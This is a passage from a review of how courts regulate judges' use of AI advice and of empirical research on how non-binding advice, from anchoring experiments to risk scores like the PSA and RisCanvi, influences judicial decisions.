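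This right to stop gives a judge more than the power to make the final decision, because it lets her avoid the advice altogether. Yet the same document encourages courts to develop software that warns when a ruling deviates from similar cases. A judge may be free to close the system and still know that a supervisor could receive an alert about her ruling, so departing from the advice may have practical drawbacks for her.

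In Colombia, a judge's use of a chatbot led to a constitutional ruling. A family wanted a health insurer to waive the fees for an autistic boy's therapy. In January 2023 the appeal judge ruled for the boy and quoted ChatGPT's answers in the judgment. One of the judge's questions to ChatGPT was whether an autistic minor is exempt from such fees, which was close to asking how to decide the case.

In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court reviewed his ruling and found no breach of due process. The judge had already reached and justified his decision when he turned to ChatGPT, so the chatbot had not replaced his reasoning. The Court held that AI cannot replace the judge in assessing evidence, giving reasons and deciding. It also called for transparency and verification, and ordered the body that administers Colombia's courts to issue guidance.

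The judge's ruling survived partly because he decided before consulting the AI. T-323 is unusual in giving weight to that order, but it does not require judges to decide first. It would also be hard to apply to a judge who was less open, because without a dated note of her first view, an AI answer that shaped her ruling can look the same as one that confirmed it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615, the most detailed of these texts, in March 2025. The resolution prohibits some systems, including those that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. Much as the EU does, it classifies systems as high-risk if they reach conclusions about how the law or precedents apply to particular facts.

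In Brazil, a system that drafts supporting text for a ruling can be classed as low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives it instructions, especially on the merits. In the deposit case, the system would be low-risk if the judge told it, "The landlord loses because the email doesn't replace an inventory; write that up," but high-risk if she asked it who should win.

The distinction protects the judge's first view from the system's influence, because she has to form it before the drafting starts. But a mistake in that view can still reach the ruling, because she no longer tests the view by writing the reasons herself. The EU draft guidelines do the opposite, classing drafting systems as high-risk and exempting some tools that check a draft the judge has written.

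International guidance is more general. The Council of Europe's justice-efficiency commission adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018. Under the charter's principle of user control, legal professionals should be able to review the data behind a result and should not be bound to follow it. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) set out principles including human oversight, transparency and auditability. Neither text binds courts, and a country could satisfy the charter's wording on user control by giving judges only a formal option to reject the AI's advice.

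### What the rules leave open

Sorting the rules by what they regulate shows how much they have in common.

| Rules | Who decides | What the system may output | What the judge must do before relying on it | What someone must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | The judge | Nothing that determines the outcome or displaces her reasoning | Read the documents; review, verify and approve the output | No general duty to describe preparatory work |
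| EU AI Act | A human | Analysis, recommendations and drafts, with high-risk duties | Oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias | Automatic logs |
| China | The judge | Material for reference only | No fixed step, but she may refuse the help | Little about individual uses |
| Colombia (T-323) | The judge | Nothing that replaces her reasoning | Verify the output | How she used AI |
| Brazil | The judge | Most things, with some prohibited systems | Interpret, verify and revise the output | An automatic internal log when generative AI helps draft a ruling |

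The column on who decides is nearly uniform and the least informative, because even a judge who signs every draft unread would formally be the one deciding. The differences in the other columns matter more. For example, Brazil's log would let a court find out which rulings involved AI, while English judges generally don't have to disclose that they used it.

Few of these rules address the order in which the judge sees things. The Colombian court considered order after the fact, and under Brazil's rules and the EU draft guidelines it affects a system's risk class. None of the three requires a judge to record her own view before she opens a recommendation. Quebec's optional checklist comes closest, as it includes a question about whether she formed and recorded her own analysis first.

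The form of the advice gets even less attention. A system could give the judge in the deposit case one figure or a range, one conclusion or the best argument for each side, a finished judgment or a list of questions. The EU and Brazil attach different duties to some of these forms, but once a system is lawful, hardly any rule affects which one she sees first. A court could comply with nearly everything in the table and still show her "Order the landlord to repay £1,800" as soon as she opens the file.

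One reason may be that the existing rules are easier to enforce. A court can check whether a judge signed a ruling, whether a tool had approval and whether a log exists, but not whether she had made up her mind before she read the advice. Software could record this by hiding the recommendation until she entered a provisional view, although she could get around this by typing anything. Whether such a requirement would be worth the extra work depends on how strongly advice influences judges who are free to reject it.

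## How non-binding advice from people has influenced judges

Long before AI existed, judges received advice they could reject. Prosecutors propose sentences, and the EU's highest court hears a legal adviser's opinion before it rules. Many American judges consult sentencing guidelines they don't have to follow. Because this advice comes from people, it can't show how judges would treat advice from a machine, but researchers have studied it for decades, partly with working judges and real cases.

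### Sentences and dice

In the best-known experiment, the advice contained no information. Englich (2006) describes it in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of research she did with Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. Participants read a file on a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Each then threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their questionnaire. The dice were loaded, so the demand was always three or nine months on probation. Participants said whether it was too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence.

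Participants who rolled the higher demand gave longer sentences. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman reports average sentences of eight months after a roll of nine and five months after a roll of three, which gives an anchoring index of (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5. Because the averages are rounded, the exact index could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67. Students guessing at uncertain quantities had an index of 0.49, so legal training doesn't seem to have protected these participants much.

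The participants in this experiment were junior lawyers playing the role of a judge, although people who retell it often call them judges. They had some early experience of criminal courts, and 79% of them said the dice roll was irrelevant to their sentence. Another experiment in the series used practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience. Those given the higher demand still chose longer sentences, even though they had been told that the number was random.

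*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) reports similar effects from numbers that judges are more likely to see in practice. The experiments involved more than 600 trial judges in three countries. The table combines some of the results with Englich's.

| What varied | Who decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence proposed by a first-year computer science student in the role of prosecutor | Experienced trial judges | Sentences moved towards the student's figure |
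| A journalist's question: is the sentence above or below one year, or three years? | Legal professionals | Sentences moved towards the figure in the question |
| Whether the judge set the sentence in months or in years | Trial judges | Shorter sentences in months |
| Whether the judge knew of a legal cap on damages | Trial judges | Higher awards with the cap |
| Whether the claimant mentioned an award from a television court show | Trial judges | The mention influenced awards |

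All these cases were hypothetical, and judges may take more care with real defendants. Englich also cites analyses of actual court files which found that judges gave heavy weight to prosecutors' requests. But prosecutors ask for harsher sentences when the crime is worse, so those files can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the crime's severity.

Researchers disagree about whether experience protects judges from anchoring. In the studies Englich reviews, experienced judges were influenced as much as junior lawyers and differed only in being more certain of their answers. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude from the wider research that experience reduces anchoring without eliminating it, and that having to explain a decision also reduces it. Warnings seem to do little. Englich cites general anchoring research in which neither forewarning people nor motivating them to be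 accurate reduced the effect. This suggests that the EU's rule that users of high-risk AI should "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on it may not help much.

### The combined experiments

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They measured anchoring by *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual answers vary).

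In studies with a control group that saw no anchor, *d* was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73). In studies without such a group, it was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12), probably because they compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two pull answers in opposite directions. If judges deciding the deposit case without advice chose deductions for the floor with a standard deviation of £200, an effect of 0.58 would move the average deduction by £116.

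The true effects may be smaller, because Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out weak ones. They also found preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the anchor affect how strong anchoring is. Relevance matters a great deal here because AI advice, unlike a dice roll, is usually about the case. The pool also mixes laypeople with legal professionals, so 0.58 is not an estimate for judges.

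Nearly all of this research is about numbers, but much AI advice is about who should win. Whether the findings apply to that kind of advice depends on how anchoring works. According to one theory, selective accessibility, a judge who considers a nine-month sentence first asks herself whether it could be right. This brings to mind the facts that support it, and she is still thinking of them when she chooses her own figure. If that theory is right, reading "the tenant should win" could have the same effect as reading a number.

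A rival theory, scale distortion, holds that an anchor changes how people express an opinion as a number, but not the opinion itself. Rachlinski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave lower estimates of a giraffe's weight in pounds if they had first estimated a raccoon's weight. Estimating the raccoon's weight did not change their estimates of the giraffe's height or of how many grand pianos would balance it. If legal anchoring works the same way, a recommended deduction could distort the sum without affecting the judge's view of the email.

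Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither theory. Research on mock jurors is mixed. When claimants asked for more money, jurors awarded more without thinking the injury was any worse, which fits scale distortion. But Englich notes that the amount requested also affected how likely jurors thought the defendant was to have caused the injury. If that is true of judges too, a suggested sum could influence who wins.

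### The Advocate General

The closest human counterpart to an AI recommendation with reasons is the opinion of an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice. The Advocate General studies the case and publicly presents a reasoned opinion on how to decide it. The judges then deliberate in secret, without the Advocate General. In a 2021 judgment included in Mori and colleagues' data, the Court said that neither the Advocate General's submissions nor the reasoning behind them binds it. In a 2018 judgment from the same data, the Court said that a party cannot have the hearing reopened merely because it disagrees with the opinion. The parties can therefore read the opinion but normally cannot respond to it.

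Philippe Léger, a former Advocate General, saw no threat to the Court in such advice, because "Judges are grown-ups capable of making up their own minds." Several scholars have tried to test this by counting how often the Court agrees with the Advocate General's opinion. One found agreement in 88% of cases over six months in 1996, and another found it in 91% of cases from 1961 to 1977 in which a member state was accused of breaking EU law.

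Even agreement that high is possible without influence. Suppose every case has one right answer and one wrong one, and that the Advocate General and the Court each independently find the right one 95% of the time. They will both be right in 90.25% of cases (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong in 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), so they will agree in 90.5%. Low agreement doesn't rule out influence either. A court that agrees with its adviser in 60% of cases might have reached the same result in only 30% without the advice.

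*An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General* (Arrebola, Mauricio and Jimenez Portilla, 2016) uses a statistical model to separate influence from agreement. It covers 285 cases from 1994 to 2014 in which someone asked the Court to annul an EU act, such as a regulation. The model estimates how the chance of annulment changed with the Advocate General's advice, holding constant the type of claimant, the identity of the Advocate General, the number of judges, the subject and the kind of act.

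Their headline result is that the Court is about 67 per cent more likely to annul an act when the Advocate General advises it to. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service repeats the figure in the same form. But the method subtracts one probability from another, so 67 is a number of percentage points. The Court annulled 35% of the acts in the sample. If Advocates General recommended annulment equally often, a gap of 67 percentage points would imply that the Court annulled about 12% of acts when advised not to and 79% when advised to. An increase of 67 per cent would raise the 12% only to 20%.

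### Did the opinion cause the ruling?

Arrebola and colleagues recognised that when the law is clear, the Advocate General and the Court may reach the same answer independently. In a blog post, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells argued that the way they classified cases undermined their check for this possibility. They had grouped inadmissible claims, which the Court rejects on fairly simple procedural grounds, with claims it dismisses after a full analysis. The Court might also reject many claims to control its workload, whatever the Advocate General advised. Sanchez-Graells suggested using cases decided without an Advocate General's opinion as a control group.

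In *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law*, Arrebola, Mauricio and Jimenez replied that comparing cases with and without an Advocate General's opinion would be like testing radiotherapy by comparing cancer patients with people who have colds. They are right, because the Court dispenses with an opinion only when a case raises no new point of law, so those cases are easier to begin with. They also said they had merged categories to keep the results reliable, and conceded that they could never prove causation beyond doubt.

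Their remaining defence is that the model classified 81% of the cases correctly, although predicting "not annulled" every time would have been right in 65%. But that accuracy doesn't show that the advice influenced the judges. One doctor's diagnosis will usually predict another's, even if they have never spoken, because both examined the same patient.

The estimate also stayed near 67 points as the researchers added more factors to the model, which they took as a sign that those factors were not biasing it. But none of the factors directly measures how strong the claim was. An obvious legal defect in a regulation would lead both the Advocate General and the Court towards annulment, and the estimate would wrongly include some of that agreement as the Advocate General's influence. The 67 points are therefore best read as an upper estimate, although the true effect could be larger if the model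 understates influence in some other way.

Arrebola and colleagues describe an experiment that would test influence more directly. An Advocate General would write two opposite opinions on one case and give them to two groups of judges, with each group believing that it alone was deciding the case. They rightly dismiss this as unworkable, since it would mean deceiving the judges of a real court. They add that other factors, such as the judges' own prejudices, could still affect the results.

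Sadl and Sankari (2017) studied EU citizenship cases in *The elusive influence of the advocate general on the Court of Justice*. They found that the Court was more inclined to adopt the reasoning and solution of an Advocate General with a certain career background and seniority. Influence was weaker in the Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears important cases. The link with seniority suggests that the Court doesn't agree with its advisers only because both read the same law, though senior Advocates General may read the law better or get different cases. An AI system's reputation could similarly affect its influence, regardless of the quality of its advice in a given case.

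If the Advocate General influences the Court, anyone who influences the Advocate General may influence the Court too. Opinions are public and signed, so governments can see which Advocates General side with them, and an Advocate General may hope for reappointment. Arrebola and colleagues cite research finding that governments can sometimes influence these opinions. The judges vote in secret, which protects them from such pressure, but some of it could still reach them through the Advocate General's advice.

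### When the advice contains a mistake

It is also hard to tell whether sentencing guidelines influence judges or judges just agree with them. A guideline converts facts about the crime and the offender's record into a recommended range of sentences. Judges give longer sentences where guidelines recommend them, but they would do much of that without the guidelines, since both judges and the people who write guidelines think robbery is worse than shoplifting.

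Studying the introduction of guidelines avoids part of this problem. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (*Texas Law Review*) reports that American state guidelines, including voluntary ones, can help shorten sentences and reduce differences between judges and between racial groups. This supports the claim that shared advice makes judges more consistent. But a state that adopts guidelines may also be changing how it punishes crime in other ways at the same time.

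Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found a better test in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, using mistakes in calculating the recommended range. People calculate the range on a worksheet, and they sometimes add up the points wrongly or read the wrong box. Suppose two defendants committed equally serious burglaries and have similar records, so each should have a recommended range of 12 to 24 months, but a mistake changes the second defendant's range to 18 to 36. The mistake changes the advice without changing the case, so if defendants whose ranges were mistakenly raised tend to get longer sentences, the advice is the likely reason.

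The data came from Maryland, where the guidelines are advisory. According to a 2011 working-paper version of the study, about a tenth of the recommendations contained calculation errors. The results depended on the type of crime:

- **Drug offences:** the direct effect of the recommendation was about half the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences.
- **Violent offences:** the effect was again about half when the mistake made the recommendation too high. Judges responded more strongly when it was too low.
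- **Property offences:** there was no evidence of a direct effect. The researchers suggest that judges see so many of these cases that they don't rely on the worksheet.

The result for drug offences shows that a simple comparison can make the effect of a recommendation look about twice as large as it is. If sentences were eight months longer where the recommended sentence was ten months longer, about four of those eight months would come from the recommendation. The other four would come from facts that would have led the judge to a longer sentence anyway. If the same were true of the Advocate General, the effect would fall from 67 points to about 34, but nobody knows whether it is.

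Accidental errors provide a better test than the other methods because they come close to random assignment in real cases. Researchers could not ethically plant false recommendations in real defendants' files, but clerks' accidental mistakes can serve the same purpose. The method fails if prosecutors who want a lenient sentence miscalculate on purpose, or if errors are more common in complicated cases that judges would have treated differently anyway.

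Even this test measures whether advice influences judges, not whether they are irrational to follow it. A judge who knows that nine in ten worksheets are correct has good reason to trust the one in front of her, though she will sometimes trust a wrong one. A defendant can then spend longer in prison because of someone else's arithmetic error, even though the judge acted reasonably given what she knew.

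### *Peugh* and the force of advisory guidelines

The US Supreme Court had to decide in *Peugh v. United States* (2013) whether a change in the advice given to judges could count as increasing a punishment. Federal sentencing guidelines have been advisory since 2005. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months. By the time a court sentenced him, a newer version recommended 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The US constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that the new guidelines had not increased Peugh's punishment, because the judge was free to ignore them.

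The Court sided with Peugh by five votes to four. The majority noted that a judge must calculate the recommended range before choosing a sentence and justify any departure from it, while an appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. It also relied on figures showing that judges rarely departed from the range unless the government asked them to. It concluded that the guidelines anchor judges' discretion, and that a higher range creates a significant risk of a higher sentence. Rachlinski and colleagues cite the ruling as a sign that even the Supreme Court recognises the power of authoritative anchors.

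Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought that any such risk came from the guidelines' persuasive force, not from any legal effect. His objection matters for AI advice, which would usually have only persuasive force. The majority relied heavily on the procedure around the guidelines, such as judges' duties to start from the range and to explain departures. A judge who receives an AI memo has neither duty unless her court creates one. If the court required her to explain every override, the AI's advice would start to resemble the guidelines in *Peugh*, even if the court's rules still called it non-binding.

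### From dice to legal analysis

A dice roll contains no information about the thief, so any influence it has is a mistake. But if an AI memo's legal analysis points out a precedent that the judge in the deposit case had missed, she should change her mind. The dice experiment therefore shows that lawyers can be influenced by an irrelevant number, but it doesn't show how much of a good memo's influence is undue. Rachlinski and colleagues make a similar point about the sticker price of a car, which is usually a sensible place to start even though buyers expect to pay less.

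The Advocate General's opinion most resembles AI advice in form, because it is a reasoned analysis of a particular case. But its author is a named person with a reputation to protect, and several of the Court's judges read it and then argue with one another, so a colleague may notice a weakness that one of them overlooks. The judge in the deposit case would read her memo alone, with nobody to point out a weakness she missed.

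Her situation is closer to that of the trial judges in Maryland, who received an official-looking recommendation that was usually right and occasionally wrong. Unlike their worksheet, an AI memo includes arguments for its conclusion, which could help her catch a mistake or make a mistaken conclusion easier to justify. Rereading the memo won't reveal a precedent that the system never found, whereas a judge can find an error in a worksheet by adding up the points again.

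If the researchers' explanation is right, the result for property offences suggests that advice has less influence on judges who know a type of case well. AI advice might then have the most influence in unfamiliar cases, where judges most need help but are also least able to assess its quality.

Judges would face anchors even without AI advice. Rachlinski and colleagues argue that a judge usually constructs a sum from the information in front of her, rather than starting with a fixed one that an anchor then distorts. In the deposit case, that information already includes the £1,800 the landlord has kept, and perhaps his own estimate for repairing the floor. If the system recommends £600, she has another possible anchor alongside the numbers chosen by someone who wants to win. Experiments have given inconsistent answers on whether a second anchor can weaken the first, according to Bystranowski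 and colleagues.

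## How judges respond to algorithmic recommendations

Courts gave judges machine recommendations long before language models could write a legal memo. Most came from risk scores, which Virginia introduced for sentencing in 2003. A risk score is much simpler than an analysis of the deposit case, but researchers have studied how these scores affect judges in tens of thousands of real cases, some of them in randomised trials. None of the court studies in this section tested advice from a language model.

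### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge (strictly, a court commissioner) decides how the person can go free before trial. The judge can order a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, and adds a flag for violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

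In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation only for the even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job or family.

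The early results covered 1,891 cases and seemed to show that the printout made no difference. The judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each half of the trial, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall impact on decisions.

According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge in this trial agreed with the PSA's recommendations 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% of the time with it. The printout therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points, and removed just under a fifth of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores, gives a better-known figure from the trial, reporting that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time. But 70% is how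 often the judge agreed with recommendations they had not seen.

Their case counts also explain why the total number of bonds did not change.

| PSA recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

The judge became more lenient when the PSA recommended leniency and harsher when it recommended bail. The two changes cancelled out, so a court that monitored only its overall bail rate would have missed both.

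The table also separates influence from agreement, which the studies of the Advocate General could not do. Among cases with a printout, cash bail was 40 points more common when the PSA recommended it. Among cases without a printout, the difference was 28 points, because the judge's decisions and the PSA's recommendations were based on the same criminal records. Only about 12 of the 40 points came from the advice.

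Ben-Michael and colleagues also checked whether the advice reduced mistakes. They counted a decision as a mistake if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The first kind of mistake is hard to count because nobody can observe how a person who received cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

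Random assignment gets around this. Suppose 700 people in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. If 550 of them received one in the first group and 560 in the second, the judge imposed unnecessary bail on 150 people in the first group and 140 in the second, a difference of 10. The researchers don't know the total is 700, but the difference would still be 10 if the total were 750, as long as it is the same in both groups.

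The researchers found no significant change in the rate of mistakes. The judge also got no better at choosing which recommendations to override. The judge may still have used the advice, but the decisions it changed did not become measurably more accurate.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of people in the PSA group and 27% in the other group committed new offences, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Danser and colleagues think this is probably because the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and because bail seems to have changed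 the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a large influence on bail decisions would hardly have affected crime.

The prosecution and defence also saw the PSA whenever the judge did, so some of its influence may have come through the lawyers' arguments. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. "Well, I think it's a close call," the official said, before ordering a signature bond in line with the PSA. If advice changes any decisions, they are probably close ones like this, though the official might have chosen the same bond without it.

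### Why the rate of agreement says little

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a second trial of the PSA, in Utah. Conditions were very different from those in the first trial, with judges deciding from a paper file, without a hearing or argument from lawyers. The judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. Among people the PSA recommended releasing without cash bail, they released about 20% when they had not seen the recommendation and 28% when they had.

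| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| How the judge decided | Hearing with lawyers | Paper file |
| Agreement without seeing the PSA | 70% | 42% |
| Agreement after seeing it | 76% | 48% |
| Effect of the advice | About 6 points | About 6 points |

The PSA had about the same effect in Wisconsin as in Utah, although judges' decisions matched its recommendations more often in Wisconsin. That difference existed before anyone saw a recommendation, because the Dane County judge's views happened to be closer to what the PSA recommended. Agreement rates alone would therefore exaggerate the PSA's influence in Wisconsin relative to Utah.

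The same problem affects comparisons between judges. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them least. But a lenient judge who never opened the assessment would also appear to follow most recommendations to release. The judges' area, age and previous occupation helped to predict who followed the advice, though half the variation was unexplained.

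### Two accounts of Virginia

Virginia was the first state to build a risk score into its sentencing guidelines, aiming to give the lowest-risk drug and property offenders alternatives to prison. Judges could reject the recommendation and often did. According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, only 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016, and the rate varied widely between judges and between circuits. Most judges also reported having too few alternatives to prison. A lack of places in treatment or supervision programmes may therefore explain some of the apparent resistance to the score.

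Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to risk scores but departed from the algorithm's recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences, those with low scores received shorter ones, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

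A later study of Virginia, by Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University, reached a more positive conclusion. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the study covered over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. A recommendation for an alternative sentence made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by an average of nearly a month.

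The two studies may disagree less than it seems, because they measure different things. Stevenson and Doleac measure how sentencing changed when the state adopted the score, while the Tulane figures measure how a recommendation affected the low-risk offenders who received one. If the score shortens 50 low-risk offenders' sentences by a month each and lengthens 50 high-risk offenders' sentences by a month each, the low-risk group serves less time but the total time in prison stays the same. Dane County's bail decisions cancelled out in a similar way.

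The Tulane figures could also overstate the score's influence, because low-risk offenders would have received lighter sentences than others even without a score. As with Maryland's guidelines, the result depends on how well the study separated the recommendation's effect from that of the facts behind it. The years studied could matter too, because a fading effect would look larger in an analysis that gives more weight to the early years.

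Ho's claim that following the advice reduces reoffending needs similar caution. Reoffending was about 14% where the judge accepted a recommended alternative and nearly 26% where the judge chose incarceration instead. But judges may have jailed people who seemed dangerous for reasons missing from the score, such as threats made in court. Those people might have reoffended more often whatever sentence they received.

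In both studies, judges rejected lenient advice more often for Black defendants. In Ho's analysis, Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative sentence than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the same pattern in Kentucky, where a pretrial tool increased racial disparities without increasing releases overall. The tool could have given two defendants the same recommendation and helped only one of them, so the average influence of a recommendation doesn't show whose cases it influences.

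### RisCanvi and the two-button screen

Officials in Catalonia, Spain, seem to behave very differently from American judges. They use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Saura and Aragó that these officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners RisCanvi classed as high-risk went on to reoffend, a figure the officials don't see when they use the system.

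Officials may not be deferring blindly, because a rating can be informative even if only 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk reoffend. Suppose RisCanvi rates 100 of 1,000 prisoners as high-risk and 18 of them reoffend, while 45 of the other 900 do. The high-risk prisoners are then more than three times as likely to reoffend as the rest (18% against 5%), so an official who confirmed all 1,000 ratings might not be overlooking anything. The 3.2% has the same weakness as the 70% from Dane County, because it doesn't account for how often the officials would have reached the same rating alone.

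The difference in task probably explains part of the gap. A Catalan official judges how risky a prisoner is, which is also what RisCanvi estimates. A Wisconsin judge can accept a defendant's high score and still order a signature bond, perhaps because the charge is minor or the defendant would lose a job in jail. That order counts as a disagreement even though the judge accepts the score.

The design of the screen may also affect how officials respond. RisCanvi shows the official its assessment with one button to confirm it and another to modify it, so the official never has to enter an independent rating. Agudo and colleagues think this encourages people to adjust the system's answer rather than work out their own. In their experiments with laypeople judging invented criminal cases, wrong advice harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before judging the case themselves.

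The users also differ. Judges have legal protection against pressure over individual decisions, while a prison official has a manager and may have to defend changing the system's rating if the prisoner later commits a crime. An official who confirms the rating can cite it to justify the decision.

The available figures aren't enough to determine how much each of these causes contributes to the gap. But the effect of the screen would be easy to test by having half the officials enter a rating in a blank field before they see RisCanvi's, then comparing the two groups' ratings. The screen is also the cause most likely to recur in AI advice to judges, since a draft ruling with buttons to approve or edit it is the same kind of screen.

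### How an experiment can change reliance

Running a trial can itself affect how much judges rely on advice. In Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, the starting point is that judges try to be consistent. A judge who sees a score in only half of her cases may decide to ignore it in all of them, so that she treats everyone alike. In one version of their model, she follows the advice in the next case only if

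cases seen with advice ÷ all cases seen so far > τ

where τ is a threshold that depends on the judge. Suppose τ is 0.6. In a trial that provides advice in half the cases, she rarely or never crosses the threshold, and researchers find almost no effect. If the court then gives her advice in every case, she starts following it whenever it differs from her own view. The trial would have measured her behaviour correctly and still given the court the wrong forecast.

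Consistency could also hide the advice's influence. A judge who learns from the printouts that the PSA gives heavy weight to missed court dates may begin to do the same in cases without a printout. Both groups of cases would then reflect the advice, so comparing them would understate its effect.

Raji and Liu model two other features that an experimenter controls. Judges may respond less as a tool issues more high-risk warnings, because a court can act on only so many. They may also respond less as they see more of its mistakes. Raji and Liu simulated these effects with the Dane County data, so their results show how far a trial could mislead, not how the judge there thought. They also point out that the early data covers only one judge. Its 1,891 cases are good evidence about that judge but much weaker evidence about judges in general.

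One remedy is to give some judges advice in, say, a fifth of their cases and others in four-fifths, and see whether the second group relies on it more. Most courts have too few judges for this, so several courts would have to take part.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a laboratory experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. However, Agudo and colleagues point out that the participants had already given their own answers and knew the program was right only 68% of the time. Either fact could have kept reliance low. Neither condition holds for a judge who, before forming a view, reads a memo from a tool with no published error rate.

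### From a score to a legal analysis

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They rely mainly on the Dane County trial, judges' frequent overrides and the fading effect in Virginia, which they think should ease fears of automation bias. Their review covers mostly American risk scores and leaves out tools for legal research and drafting.

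The first half of their conclusion is well supported, since a shift of about six points in both Dane County and Utah is modest by most standards. The claim about over-reliance is weaker, because a judge can override often and still follow the wrong recommendations. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, for example, a judge could reject 30 and still accept all 10 of the wrong ones. Detecting automation bias requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and most of these studies can only estimate that.

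Even the modest effect may not carry over to a legal memo. A judge can accept a risk score and still decide against its recommendation, but a memo on the deposit case addresses the same question she does, so she has little left to decide if she accepts its reasoning.

Judges also know things that a risk score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse as an example. When this extra information is useful, it gives a judge a good reason to depart from the score. That reason is much weaker when the advice comes from a language model that was given the whole file. The advice can even answer an objection before the judge thinks of it. In a tenancy dispute, for example, it can explain why the tenant's email doesn't replace an inventory.

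How often judges override recommendations also depends on how much work it takes. In the Dane County trial, the judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations, and overriding took no more effort than agreeing. The rate would probably be lower if rejecting a draft ruling meant spending an afternoon writing a new one.

However, a careful judge might be better at rejecting a bad memo than a bad score, because a memo makes claims she can check against the statute and the file, while a score of 5 contains no argument to examine. It is uncertain whether she would do so under time pressure, because a poor argument in good prose takes longer to spot than an odd score.

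The studies of risk scores are good evidence that judges do not automatically follow algorithmic recommendations, but they provide little basis for predicting how judges would respond to a well-written analysis that has already done most of the judges' work. Ben-Michael and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3, make its own decisions in the Dane County cases, but the judge never saw them.

### When a judge and an AI disagree

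Two experiments in Japan came close to testing whether people discount a legal recommendation simply because it comes from a machine. In Japan's lay judge system, citizens and professional judges decide serious criminal cases together. For *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) recruited more than 1,700 members of the public for each experiment and had them read about a murder. One case involved a woman who killed her husband, and the other a man who killed his terminally ill mother.

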